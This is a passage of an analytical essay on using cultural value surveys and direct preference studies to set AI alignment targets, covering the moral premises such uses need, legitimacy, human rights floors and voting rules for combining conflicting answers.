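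The dates of interviews can also create differences between countries. ISSP teams collected answers between late 2022 and early 2026, so some respondents answered around the time ChatGPT appeared and others after chatbots had been available for three years. Using values from the World Values Survey's seventh wave to explain AI attitudes in 2026 adds another gap of four to nine years. A researcher would have to compare people interviewed at about the same time before treating a value score as the cause of a country's nervousness about AI.

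## Asking people directly how AI should behave

Researchers can learn more about how people want AI to behave by describing an assistant, or showing several possible replies, and asking people what they want. A developer can't work out how a chatbot should answer a worried parent from the fact that a population is nervous about AI. Asking directly also saves researchers from inferring the answer from a value score, which can mislead even when it is accurate.

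### Why people may not want an assistant that shares their values

People can want an AI assistant to do a job that doesn't require it to agree with them. A devout woman may take moral questions to her imam and want a chatbot only to report what different schools of Islamic law say about divorce. A man who prizes his independence may want firm medical advice, because he can't judge chest pain himself and is still free to ignore the advice.

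In *ValueCompass*, Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2025) asked 112 people in seven countries questions based on Schwartz's values about AI in healthcare, education, writing and public services. Participants considered ambition, wealth and enjoying life irrelevant to AI, and many wanted it to be neutral and subordinate to people. The study had only four people per country for each topic, so it can illustrate such wishes but can't show how common they are.

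A larger group expressed similar wishes in *CoVal*, an OpenAI project in which Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) had about 1,000 people write and rate criteria for replies to contested prompts. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one of the top criteria was a tone that neither praised nor condemned the practice. For a question about universal basic income, participants on average rated taking a one-sided stance negatively. But when a manager called women too emotional to lead and asked how to avoid hiring them, participants wanted the model to challenge the stereotype.

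### Control and connection in the United States and China

*How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI* (Ge, Xu and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 127 European Americans, 105 African Americans and 116 Chinese people online. Each participant read about one of six imagined AI systems, such as a home manager, a tutor or a wildlife monitor. Participants rated how important it was for people to control what the AI does and to feel a connection with it, then chose between pairs of descriptions of an ideal AI.

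| | European Americans | African Americans | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of control (1–5) | 4.21 | 4.08 | 3.72 |
| Importance of connection (1–5) | 2.61 | 3.13 | 3.81 |
| Prefer AI with feelings | 24% | 44% | 82% |
| Prefer AI with autonomy | 28% | 48% | 76% |

Chinese participants also considered control important, but less so than European Americans did. If the ratings roughly follow bell curves, the two groups overlap by about 79 per cent on control and only 56 per cent on connection. The gap on connection is unusually wide, since two countries overlap by 84 per cent on the average World Values Survey measure.

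A developer who relied on the World Values Survey could easily have predicted the opposite result for control. In that survey, 79 per cent of Chinese respondents and 56 per cent of Americans named independence as an important quality for children, which might suggest that Chinese users would want more control over a machine. The two findings are compatible, because someone who values independence in children can still want a computer to be companionable.

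Ge and colleagues attribute their results to differences in how people see themselves. They argue that European Americans tend to see a person as separate from the environment and acting on it, while Chinese people tend to see a person as connected to the environment and shaped by it. A separate pilot survey supported this. Asked for their ideal on a scale from 1 (the environment strongly influences the person) to 7 (the person strongly influences the environment), European Americans averaged 4.47 and Chinese respondents averaged 3.62. The main survey didn't include this question, so the researchers couldn't check whether the same individuals who see themselves as connected to their environment also want connection with AI.

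The samples are another weakness. The Chinese participants were younger, and 70 per cent of them were men, compared with 46 per cent of the European Americans. The researchers excluded a third of the Chinese recruits for failing attention checks. The differences in the groups' answers remained when the researchers included those recruits, and when they adjusted for age, gender, income and familiarity with AI. Still, 116 people recruited online can't represent China, and nobody in the study used an actual AI assistant.

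### Choosing between actual replies

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) was an early attempt to collect judgements of real replies from a varied group. Its 1,500 participants, all English-speaking crowdworkers, described their backgrounds and how they wanted models to behave. They then rated models' replies in conversations that often touched on values or cultural controversies. The group included census-representative samples from Britain and the United States, but according to *PLURAL* (2026), PRISM leans heavily towards Western countries. Participants also rated their own conversations, so differences between groups could reflect what they talked about as well as how they judged the replies.

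People can only choose among the replies they see. When people tell a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss, some may want a reply that draws on faith and others a secular one. If every reply they see is secular, their ratings won't show that some of them wanted a religious one.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) compares the replies people choose with the replies models give. The polling company YouGov surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts with four replies to each: two from opposite ends of a value dimension, a balanced one, and an ordinary reply from Meta's Llama 3.3. Most prompts used one of the two axes of the Inglehart–Welzel map. On the traditional–secular axis, choosing the secular reply scored 1, the balanced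 one 0.5 and the traditional one 0, and the researchers averaged each person's scores.

In all five countries, people's scores clustered around the middle, but many people fell clearly into each of the map's four quadrants. The researchers also gave the prompts to 21 language models, whose English replies were almost all secular and self-expressive. Only 41 per cent of people scored within the range the models covered.

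This is good evidence that people want different things from a chatbot, but it doesn't show that models fail the other 59 per cent. Someone who always picks the balanced reply gets 0.5, and so does someone who wants a religious reply about grief and a secular one about work. The main analysis also left out every case in which a person preferred the Llama reply, even though an ordinary model did well in those cases.

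Zhang and colleagues found that a simple prompt made the choices more varied. When they sampled four replies separately, only 15 per cent of the sets included a traditional reply. When they asked one model to write four replies "that represent diverse values", 60 per cent of the sets did. They used this method to build the Community Alignment dataset, which contains 233,319 comparisons by people in the same five countries. At least ten people judged each of more than 2,500 sets of replies, so researchers can compare their judgements of the same text.

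### What OpenAI asked and what it changed

OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank four replies to each of up to 20 prompts and explain their choices. A reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, ranked the same replies by how well they followed the Model Spec. People agreed with its ranking about 80 per cent of the time. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

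The 80 per cent figure may overstate how well the document matches participants' views. As OpenAI acknowledges, the ranking model had already learned from data on human preferences, which may partly explain its agreement with participants. Participants also had to read English, and about a third lived in the United States, leaving an average of 37 people in each of the other countries. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 16 percentage points.

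Researchers and a reasoning model then turned the disagreements into proposed changes, which the company reviewed internally. One accepted change clarified the rule on political content. The version that OpenAI (2025) published in October allows such content for "an unspecified or broad audience", regardless of the politician or topic, as long as it doesn't exploit the characteristics of particular people to manipulate them. It also includes an example of the model arguing that "conversion therapy" for gay and trans people is harmful, which fits the disagreement about pseudoscience.

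OpenAI didn't adopt two other popular proposals. According to a summary by the AI vendor OwnYourAI, *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), many participants wanted political content tailored to individuals, and a large share supported erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI rejected the first because it risked large-scale political targeting, and postponed the second until it had worked out safeguards. Participants had judged individual replies and didn't have to consider what would happen if millions of people, including children, could get the same replies.

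The *CoVal* data show that an average can hide large differences between individuals. Hitzig and colleagues used participants' criteria to score new replies, then checked the scores against new rankings by 685 of the original participants and 297 newcomers. For pairs of replies, the scores matched the group's combined ranking about 75 per cent of the time, but they predicted an individual's choice only slightly more than 60 per cent of the time (guessing would achieve 50).

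One of the prompts came from a parent who wanted help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay". The researchers kept four criteria as the group's main wishes. Two of them, avoiding personal opinions and affirming that same-sex relationships are as legitimate as heterosexual ones, are hard to satisfy together. The researchers would probably not have kept the second if the sample had included many Nigerians or Indonesians, since only 2 per cent of people in each country consider homosexuality justifiable.

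### Cultural background and judgements of safety

Developers also ask people to rate whether content is safe, and use the ratings to decide what a model should refuse to produce. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, tested whether a rater's place on the Inglehart–Welzel map predicts these ratings. They found only eight datasets that recorded both raters' demographic traits and where they came from. For each, they fitted a model of this form:

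rating = average + demographic traits + cultural zone + rater + item + error

The "rater" term allows for people who are strict about everything, and the "item" term allows for content that nearly everyone finds harmful. Adding the cultural zone improved the predictions in six of the eight datasets, even after the researchers accounted for age, gender and, where available, ethnicity.

Cultural zone reduced the unexplained variation between raters by only 4.6 per cent on average. The average falls to 2.7 per cent without one dataset, CulturalFrames, where the reduction was 18.5 per cent. Raters from each culture judged a different set of images in that dataset, so the effect of culture is hard to separate from that of the images. Half the datasets concern hateful or offensive texts rather than AI output. Cultural zone helped in three of the four datasets with AI output.

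A small average effect can still matter for particular items. Saakyan and colleagues sorted raters into the four quadrants of the map and looked for items that only one quadrant would call unsafe. For each quadrant, they estimated the probability that a majority of its people would do so, starting from the assumption that every rate of "unsafe" answers is equally likely. In one example, all five raters from the traditional, self-expressive quadrant judged an angry comment about the Catholic Church harmful, and none of the eight from the secular, self-expressive quadrant did:

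Traditional: 1 − 0.5<sup>6</sup> = 0.984

Secular: 0.5<sup>9</sup> = 0.002

Probability that only the traditional quadrant objects: 0.984 × (1 − 0.002) = 0.98

The researchers counted an item as culturally sensitive if this probability exceeded 0.5, and about 10 per cent of items qualified. With a threshold of 0.7, only about 3 per cent did. A quadrant needed only three raters to be included, so if all three objected in one quadrant and one of three objected in another, the probability would already be 0.64. Some of the 10 per cent therefore probably qualified by chance.

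The rest are still a reason to recruit raters from more places, because a group from one quadrant would miss them. Language models couldn't replace the missing raters. Saakyan and colleagues tested this on three text datasets. In the only one with ratings from all four quadrants, the models did not consistently predict the quadrants' judgements better than a rule that called everything unsafe.

### How direct questions compare with value surveys

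Direct questions about how AI should behave are more relevant to most decisions about a model than questions about general values. People's preference between two replies to a grieving user bears on what the model should say, while the importance of God in their lives is at best a clue. Researchers can also ask about trade-offs, as Alavi, Flek and Mai (2025) did in *Pluralistic AI Alignment*. In a cross-cultural pilot survey, they asked users whether they would accept less accuracy in return for better alignment with their values.

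Value surveys usually have better samples than direct studies, and they include people who are never online. Ge and colleagues, PRISM and OpenAI relied on people who were online and willing to take part. The YouGov survey shows that a direct study can have large, nationally representative samples, but it covered only five countries, while the 2017–2022 value surveys covered 92 countries and regions.

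Direct studies can in principle cover any topic, but their results depend on which prompts the researchers choose. OpenAI picked prompts on which people were likely to disagree, so its figures are weak evidence about ordinary requests. Comparability problems also remain. A translator can make one reply sound warmer than another. Ge and colleagues asked only one question about control, so nobody can test whether it works the same way in English and Chinese.

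One advantage of value surveys is that researchers have repeated the questions for four decades and know roughly how fast the answers change. Studies that ask people directly about AI have no comparable record, and opinions about assistants may change as the assistants do. Someone who imagined a talking home manager in Ge and colleagues' survey may feel differently after two years of using one. The direct studies therefore need repeating after major changes in what models can do, even though their data are more recent.

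A developer with a good direct study of the right topic and population should give it more weight than a country's score on a value survey. Value surveys are more useful for planning and checking such a study, because they can show which topics divide people and which populations are missing from the raters. Saakyan and colleagues, for example, found few raters from societies that are secular but focused on survival, or traditional but self-expressive. Where no direct study exists, a developer can use a value survey to make a prediction, but should test it before building it into a model.

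### Testing a prediction from a value survey

One prediction is that parents in Nigeria, where 58 per cent of people named obedience as an important quality for children, will want firmer advice about a defiant child than parents in the United States, where 21 per cent did. Researchers could test this by showing random samples of parents in both countries several prompts, each with a firm reply, one that favours giving the child reasons and a say, and a neutral one that sets out both approaches. The neutral reply matters because some people who value obedience may not want a chatbot to preach it. The same parents would also choose from the card of qualities for children, half before seeing the replies and half afterwards, so that researchers could check whether one task influences the other.

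Suppose that in both countries, 50 per cent of parents who name obedience choose the firm reply, compared with 30 per cent of the others. (These two figures are invented.) If parents name obedience as often as other adults do, the difference in values predicts this gap between the countries:

(0.58 − 0.21) × (0.50 − 0.30) = 0.074

So a 37-point gap in values becomes a gap of about 7 points in the replies people want. The researchers would need about 670 parents in each country to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the smaller gap.

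If parents who name obedience are no more likely than others in their country to choose the firm reply, their views on obedience don't predict how they want the assistant to respond, and the developer shouldn't use them for this purpose. If the countries differ by 25 points instead of 7, views on obedience explain less than a third of the gap. The researchers would then have to look for other causes, such as the wording of the replies or what people in each country expect from a machine.

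## Deciding what survey answers can justify

Even if researchers run that test and find that Nigerian parents want firmer advice than American parents, it doesn't follow that a chatbot should give it to them. A survey describes what people value or want, so a developer who uses one to decide what a model should do needs a further premise, such as "a model should give people the advice they prefer". That premise is a moral claim, which no survey can establish.

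Such a premise is easy to add without noticing. Benkler, Mosaphir and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing LLMs for Moral Value Pluralism*, used the World Values Survey to measure how far a model's values were from those of different populations, and in passing called conflicting values "equally valid". The survey can show that two populations disagree about authority, but not that both are right. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) similarly describes most values as legitimate, apart from a few shared ones about safety and human welfare. Johnson (2026), in *Measuring the Machine*, avoids the problem by using survey answers only to show which values a model expresses, not what the model ought to be. A developer also has to decide which values the model should express, because it has to give users some answer.

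A developer could use a survey to show that its own assumptions aren't shared, to provide evidence about what is right, to give a target legitimacy among the people it affects, or to predict what users will accept. Each of these four uses needs a different extra premise. One case helps to distinguish these uses. A 22-year-old man lives with his parents in a country where most people reject homosexuality, such as Nigeria or Indonesia. He tells a chatbot that he is gay and that his parents are arranging a marriage for him, and asks what he should do.

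### Questioning a developer's assumptions

Imagine that the developer's first draft of a reply encourages the man to be open with his family. The survey gives the developer a reason to think again:

1. The draft takes for granted that most families will come to accept a gay son.
2. A representative survey shows that most people in his country reject homosexuality.
3. The developer therefore can't defend the advice as common sense, and needs another reason for it.

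This conclusion is modest. It requires only a large gap between the developer's assumption and the public's answers, so a translation error of a few points doesn't affect it.

Disagreement doesn't show that no answer is better. People once disagreed about whether slavery was wrong, and one side was right. It would therefore be a mistake to infer from disagreement that a model must treat all the answers as equally good. Disagreement does mean that a developer can't justify the model's advice by saying that everybody accepts it, though the developer may still have other good reasons for the advice.

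Relativists go further and hold that moral judgements are true only relative to some culture's standards, so neither the developer nor the man's neighbours could be right in any wider sense. This view deserves to be taken seriously. In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025) argue that we can't be sure whether moral truths exist, whether they hold for everyone, or how we could come to know them. But relativism helps a developer less than it seems to. If no standard stands above all cultures, none obliges a foreign company to respect local values either. The developer would also have to say which culture's standards apply, because the man's country contains religious communities, big cities and gay people, all with their own standards.

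### Treating answers as evidence about what is right

A more ambitious developer might take the majority's view as evidence about morality itself. Condorcet's jury theorem, a result from the eighteenth century, seems to support this. If each of *n* people judges independently and has the same probability *p* of being right, the probability that the majority is right (for an odd *n*) is:

*P* = Σ<sub>k > n/2</sub> [*n*! / (*k*!(*n* − *k*)!)] *p*<sup>k</sup>(1 − *p*)<sup>n−k</sup>

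If each of 1,001 people has a 55 per cent chance of being right, the majority is right 99.9 per cent of the time. If each has a 45 per cent chance, the majority is right less than 0.1 per cent of the time, so a large group amplifies shared prejudice as much as good judgement. The theorem also assumes that people judge independently, but people who grew up with the same laws, sermons and newspapers don't. Steingrüber and Baum add that it assumes a correct answer exists, which fits badly with the moral uncertainty that makes developers want to ask the public.

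Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, make a better case for listening to the public. They argue that many, and arguably all, ethical theories rely partly on intuitions about particular cases. A developer who follows philosophers instead of the public therefore relies on the intuitions of a small and unusual group, whose answers also change with how a question is worded. Public intuitions should count too, unless they are shown to be especially untrustworthy, and should count more when people in many cultures share them.

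Their procedure builds on reflective equilibrium, the philosopher John Rawls's method of adjusting general principles and judgements about cases until they fit together. Researchers first discard answers that depend on mood, wording or an unrepresentative sample. A group of deliberators then compares the remaining preferences with several ethical theories and gives most weight to those that several theories support.

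Savulescu and colleagues try this on the Moral Machine, the online game about driverless cars, whose players tended to spare women over men:

- Kantian ethics, which gives everyone equal dignity, rules out choosing by sex.
- Utilitarianism, which aims for the most well-being, has no use for sex unless it reliably predicts well-being.
- Contractualism asks what people would choose if they didn't know who they would be, and they would want an equal chance.

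The procedure therefore excludes the preference, however popular it is. The preference for sparing the young is harder to judge, because utilitarians favour it and strict Kantians don't, and the procedure has no set method for such cases. Savulescu still concedes in the later *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics* that it isn't clear how to decide whether to revise the theory or the intuition.

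The rejection of homosexuality gets little support from this procedure. Swedes and Nigerians give opposite answers, so cultures don't agree on it. People who didn't know whether they would be gay would be unlikely to choose a rule against gay relationships, and it is hard to see how equal dignity or well-being would require one. A religious critic can reply that the result depends on which theories the deliberators admit. Savulescu and colleagues favour those that moral philosophers take seriously, whereas much of the world would start from scripture. The critic is right that the procedure won't persuade people who start there. But if scripture is their reason for rejecting homosexuality, their argument depends on the authority of scripture, and the number of people who agree adds little to it.

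#### Preferences shaped by oppression

Survey answers can also reflect what people have learned to live with. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, the philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020) cites the economist Amartya Sen's point that people with few opportunities may come to want less because they think they are entitled to no more. Philosophers call preferences formed this way adaptive preferences. A woman who has never had the chance to work may tell an interviewer that men should get jobs first when jobs are scarce, and a gay man may say that homosexuality is never justifiable. A model trained on their answers would give advice that reflects the effects of discrimination.

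*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that people construct their preferences from their values, reasons and circumstances, so preferences are information about what matters to people and shouldn't themselves be the target of alignment. For example, if most people rating a model's answers don't notice that a joke demeans a minority, training on the average rating will produce a model that tells such jokes. The paper suggests giving more weight to the people a harm affects most, who often know more about it.

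However, a developer could easily abuse the label "adaptive" by attaching it to any answer they dislike, and people in rich, secular countries have adapted to their circumstances too. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that there is no obvious way to separate legitimate from illegitimate changes in a person's values.

Looking at how people came to hold a view is safer than guessing from its content. In *Justification of principles for healthcare priority setting*, Gustavsson and Lindblom (2023) draw on research into the abolition of slavery, which found that moral bias is very hard to avoid when people reason without hearing from other social groups. They recommend including people from different groups and telling the powerful about the needs of the less powerful. If straight respondents change their answers about homosexuality after hearing from gay compatriots, their first answers deserve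 less weight. If they don't, a developer will find it harder to dismiss those answers as mere products of circumstance.

### Giving a target legitimacy

Even a developer who had the right answer would face many users who reject it. Gabriel argues that alignment is for this reason a political problem more than a search for the true moral theory. A developer could extend the argument to surveys:

1. People hold different reasonable views about how to live, and evidence and argument alone won't make them agree.
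2. Building one moral doctrine into a powerful technology therefore imposes it on people who don't share it.
3. To avoid this, developers should use principles that people with different views could accept as fair.
4. Surveys record what people accept, so they can help to find such principles.

Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A Matter of Principle?*, make a related criticism of two common alignment targets, following human intentions and being "helpful, honest and harmless". They argue that both are incomplete where a system affects several parties, and that neither adequately addresses the need to justify how AI systems operate. They propose understanding alignment as the fair treatment of claims. On this account, a gay man's claim not to be forced into marriage does not weaken because few people share his situation, whereas a poll of a thousand people would count his preference as one in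 a thousand.

The third step relies on Rawls's idea of an overlapping consensus, in which people accept the same principles for a particular area of life while keeping their own religious or philosophical reasons. One such principle might be that a chatbot must not reveal a user's secrets. A Muslim might accept it because exposing another person's private faults is a sin, a liberal because people have a right to privacy, and a utilitarian because users would otherwise stop asking for help. All three could accept it even if they disagree about homosexuality.

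The fourth step is therefore weaker than it looks. The World Values Survey measures whether people think homosexuality is justifiable, not how they think an assistant should treat a gay user. A population could judge homosexuality unjustifiable and still agree on decent rules for how an assistant treats gay users. Researchers would have to ask about those rules directly and in some detail. Gabriel cites a review of 84 documents on AI ethics that found convergence on five principles, including fairness and privacy, but deep disagreement about what they mean.

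Where no consensus exists, Gabriel suggests asking which principles people would choose behind Rawls's "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own beliefs or place in society. Someone who might turn out to be the son, the father or a devout neighbour would have reason to want a chatbot that protects the son from force and respects the father's faith. Survey answers can't replace this thought experiment, because respondents know who they are.

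#### Why an answer isn't a vote

Unlike survey respondents, voters know what they are deciding, usually hear a campaign first, and can vote differently next time. People who told an interviewer in 2018 what they thought of homosexuality didn't know that a company might train a chatbot on their answers, and they can't take those answers back. In a country with a sample of 1,200, nobody else had a say. Respondents don't deliberate either, since interviewers aren't allowed to explain the questions, let alone the arguments on each side. Gustavsson and Lindblom point out that large parts of the public have said they supported or opposed policies that didn't exist.

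A deliberative poll can fix part of this. Participants answer a questionnaire and receive a briefing with arguments for and against each option. They then spend a long weekend discussing the options in small, randomly assigned groups with a moderator, and answer the questionnaire again. According to Gustavsson and Lindblom, participants become better informed and their views stop fluctuating at random. But the groups are small, and many people can't spare a weekend. Somebody accountable to the public would still have to adopt the result.

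Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, argue that crowdsourced moral judgements and training on human ratings can look democratic without giving people who reasonably disagree any good reason to accept the outcome. Steingrüber and Baum reply that these are only techniques for building values into a model, and that either the public or experts could choose the values. They are right about the techniques, but their reply doesn't help a developer who just downloads a survey, because no public decision made that survey the target.

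The harder a model is to avoid, the more legitimacy it needs. Steingrüber and Baum give the example of an assistant that refuses to buy meat. It coerces nobody as long as people can easily shop without it or switch to another, but it would coerce people if it became the standard way to shop. The man with the arranged marriage can probably try a different chatbot, but a pupil whose school requires a particular one can't.

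#### Majorities and minorities

Even a well-run referendum wouldn't entitle the majority to decide what advice this man gets. Gabriel warns that some preferences are about how other people should live, including their sexuality, and that counting these automatically can restrict those people's freedom. Most answers to the survey question on homosexuality are preferences of this kind, since few respondents are gay.

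When everyone needs the same rule, as with speed limits, there is a good argument for letting the majority decide, because every law restricts somebody and no minority or company has a better claim. The argument is weaker for private advice, which doesn't require one answer for the whole country. Majority rule also gets much of its appeal from the idea that people are equals, and a majority can't rely on that idea when it votes to deny others the relationships it allows itself.

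### Predicting what users will accept

A developer can use a survey to predict how people will react to a chatbot without settling any of these disputes. If most people in a country reject homosexuality, a chatbot that celebrates it will probably offend many of them. Some may then stop trusting it on other subjects, such as medicine, and ignore advice that would help them. This gives the developer a practical reason to take their reaction into account.

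What people will accept can differ from what they think is right. Savulescu and colleagues describe a study in which 76 per cent of participants preferred driverless cars to save the most lives in a crash. But their willingness to buy a car that would protect them and their families was 50 on a scale from 1 to 100, and 19 for one that would sacrifice them. A company that cared only about acceptance would build the car that protects its passengers. It might also remove accurate information about HIV prevention for gay men wherever the majority found it distasteful.

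Developers can reduce this danger by letting predictions influence how a model says something, but not whether it gives people information they need. A model could explain HIV prevention in clinical language in one country and casually in another. Manner and content can't be fully separated, though, because a very discreet answer may leave out what a frightened teenager most needs to read. It helps to test the wording on the people who need the information as well as on the general public.

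In the man's case, his family's reaction matters most. The survey suggests that telling them could be dangerous, though a national average can't show how his own parents would react. The chatbot therefore has reason to ask whether he depends on them for money or a home, whether any relative would support him, and whether he could leave safely. He is a user too, and a reply written to please the majority could easily drive him away.

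### Who may speak for a country

A developer who wants to respect "the values of a country" could listen to its government, its majority or the user.

Governments can make binding rules. Gardels, in *The Babelian Tower Of AI Alignment*, quotes a 2023 Chinese rule that AI-generated content "should embody core socialist values" and must not undermine national unity. A company that operates in China has to obey the rule or leave, but the rule's legal force doesn't show that the Chinese people hold these values or that the rule is right. Gabriel rejects the idea that governing a territory gives someone the right to determine how AI is used there. An elected government has a stronger claim, particularly over matters that need a common rule, such as election advertising. A foreign company would be arrogant to override such a rule merely because its staff would have voted differently.

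Surveys give the majority a voice even where the government doesn't represent its views, but majorities change their minds. Only a small minority of Britons considered homosexuality justifiable in 1981, but a clear majority did by 2022, so a model aligned with the 1981 majority would have ended up disagreeing with most Britons. This shift supports Gabriel's warning against tying AI too closely to the morality of the present, given how many serious injustices people in the past found acceptable, though it doesn't by itself prove that the later view is better.

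*Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* proposes cultural communities as a unit between humanity and the individual, partly because there is often too little information about a new user to personalise a model's answers. Communities are a sensible starting point for etiquette or family customs. But choosing a community doesn't settle who speaks for it, because a gay son and his father may belong to the same community and disagree about what it requires.

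The son has the best claim to have his values followed in a decision that is mainly about his own life. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a good assistant as one that doesn't presume to know a person's values, helps them make an informed choice when the options are hard to compare, and respects other people too. The son's wishes would therefore count for a great deal when he decides whether to marry, but for nothing if he asked how to threaten his father. His prospective wife also has a claim, because he hasn't told her that he is gay, and a good reply would mention her.

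### Human rights as a floor

Giving the most weight to the user or the majority still leaves open what a model should refuse to do for either. Human rights are the most common proposal for a minimum standard. Gabriel sees them as a promising overlapping consensus, because people accept them for different reasons. Some believe life is sacred, others that the state owes its citizens protection, and others that rights reduce suffering. Scholars have found justifications for human rights in African, Islamic, Confucian and Western thought.

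Critics reply that this consensus is largely Western. The United Nations adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948, when it had only 58 members and much of Africa and Asia was under colonial rule. Gardels argues more broadly that no single idea of the good life or set of rights suits all peoples. This history is a good reason not to treat every current Western reading of a right as binding on everyone. But a right can be useful to people far from where it was written, and gay people in Lagos or Jakarta who appeal to privacy aren't speaking for the West. Laws defended as local tradition can also come from abroad, since many former British colonies inherited their laws against gay sex from Britain.

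The African, Arab and South-East Asian human rights charters offer another way to test the criticism. Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025), in *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, had five older models answer World Values Survey questions, then used three of them to check all the answers against the Universal Declaration and these three charters. The models whose answers were less Western were 2 to 4 per cent more likely to give answers that violated human rights, especially on gender and equality. The automated checks were 91 per cent accurate, so a difference this small is weak evidence. Still, one model agreed that "a husband should always know where his wife is", which shows how copying a range of cultural views can reproduce discrimination.

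A floor also needs somebody to interpret it. In *UDHRBench*, Raad, Morssy and colleagues (2026) put 1,124 questions based on the Universal Declaration to four models and judged 11 per cent of ChatGPT's answers and 42 per cent of Grok's to be misaligned with it. One question was whether the authorities could justifiably detain someone who had made credible public death threats but hadn't been violent. Raad and colleagues counted "yes" as a violation even when the model required a judge's oversight. But the Declaration prohibits *arbitrary* detention, and many lawyers would say that this isn't arbitrary. The same people wrote the questions and judged the answers, so the percentages partly measure how strictly they read the Declaration.

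Gabriel notes two further limits. Rights against violence have wide support but leave most questions open, while rights to goods such as health care would give a model more guidance but have less support. Human rights also mainly govern how states treat people, and it isn't obvious what they require of a chatbot.

A floor clearly settles some questions about the man with the arranged marriage. The Declaration requires the "free and full consent" of both spouses, so a chatbot shouldn't help his parents force him to marry. The Declaration's protections of privacy and personal security also count against helping anyone expose him. Whether the floor also requires a model to affirm gay relationships is more contested. The Declaration doesn't mention sexual orientation. A United Nations committee found in 1994 that laws against gay sex violate the right to privacy, but many governments still reject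 that view.

The floor also doesn't determine whether he should tell his parents, move away or stay silent for now. The chatbot can tell him plainly that he is entitled to refuse the marriage, explain the relevant law in his country and help him plan for his safety. It should then ask how much his faith, family and independence matter to him, because it can't learn that from the survey.

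## Combining conflicting answers into a target

Survey answers conflict, so a developer who decides to give them some weight also has to choose whose answers count equally, which rule combines them, and what form the target takes. Each choice can change the model's output, even if the survey answers stay the same.

### Counting people or counting countries

Suppose a survey asks in three countries whether people should defer to their elders. (The figures are invented.)

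| Country | Population | In favour | People in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,400 million | 70% | 980 million |
| B | 300 million | 30% | 90 million |
| C | 10 million | 20% | 2 million |

Counting every person equally gives a majority for deference:

(980 + 90 + 2) / 1,710 = 63 per cent

Counting every country equally gives a majority against it:

(70 + 30 + 20) / 3 = 40 per cent

If people count equally, country A has 82 per cent of the weight, and everybody in country C could change their mind without moving the result by a full percentage point. If countries count equally, one person in C has as much influence as 140 people in A.

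*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) applies voting theory to such choices. It describes a standard democratic requirement called anonymity, under which the result stays the same if two voters swap ballots. Counting countries equally violates anonymity because it gives each person in a small country more weight. Conitzer and colleagues think AI developers might sometimes have grounds for unequal weights, for example if some evaluators have more experience. Living in a small country isn't an obvious reason to give someone more weight.

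The result of weighting groups equally also depends on where the boundaries between them lie. As Wu and Bodhwani point out, splitting a group in two can increase its influence even though opinions stay the same. If country A broke up into three countries, each with 70 per cent in favour, the average across countries would rise from 40 to 52 per cent, and the majority would again be in favour.

A developer can easily end up counting countries equally by accident. National samples are roughly similar in size whatever the country's population, so averaging all the respondents in an international survey file gives each country close to equal weight. To count people equally, the developer has to weight each sample by its country's population.

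A target could represent groups other than countries. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) asks whether it should reflect global users, local communities, experts or marginalised groups. Counting only users leaves out people whom the model affects indirectly, such as a user's parents, though it may seem natural for a commercial product.

A developer can learn little about country B, where most people reject deference, from either worldwide figure (63 or 40 per cent). A worldwide percentage is useful mainly for a rule that has to be the same everywhere. For such a rule, counting people equally is easier to defend than counting countries equally, because the rule binds people.

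### Rules for combining answers

Take the 26-year-old whose parents forbid her to accept a job in another city. Say that a population consists of two groups, who rate three possible replies from 0 to 10. (The ratings are invented too.)

| Reply | Traditional group (60%) | Independent group (40%) | Average | Lower rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do as your parents wish | 7 | 1 | 4.6 | 1 |
| Take the job | 4 | 10 | 6.4 | 4 |
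| Suggest a trial year | 5 | 6 | 5.4 | 5 |

Under majority rule, the target is obedience, which 60 per cent of people put first. Under averaging, it is taking the job, and under a rule that chooses the reply least bad for the worst-off group, it is the trial year.

#### Majority

Majority rule doesn't account for how strongly people feel. Here it selects a reply that the majority moderately likes, even though it is the one the minority can hardly stand. It also treats a 51 to 49 split the same as a 99 to 1 split. Language models can hide a split in a similar way. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) compared its own method of getting models to reproduce survey answers with several others, and found that the other methods tended to settle on a single answer even when no answer had more than 60 per cent support.

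With three or more options, there may be no majority to follow. Conitzer and colleagues give an example in which 23 people rank three options, here called X, Y and Z:

| Number of people | 4 | 4 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | X | X | Y | Z | Z |
| Second choice | Y | Z | Z | X | Y |
| Third choice | Z | Y | X | Y | X |

Twelve of the 23 prefer X to Y, 13 prefer Y to Z, and 15 prefer Z to X, so every option loses to another. Three respectable voting rules then produce three winners:

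- The Borda count gives two points for a first choice and one for a second. Z wins with 25 points, ahead of Y with 24 and X with 20.
- Instant runoff eliminates Z, which has the fewest first choices, and X then beats Y by 12 to 11.
- Ranked pairs discards the narrowest of the three majorities, X over Y, which leaves Y on top.

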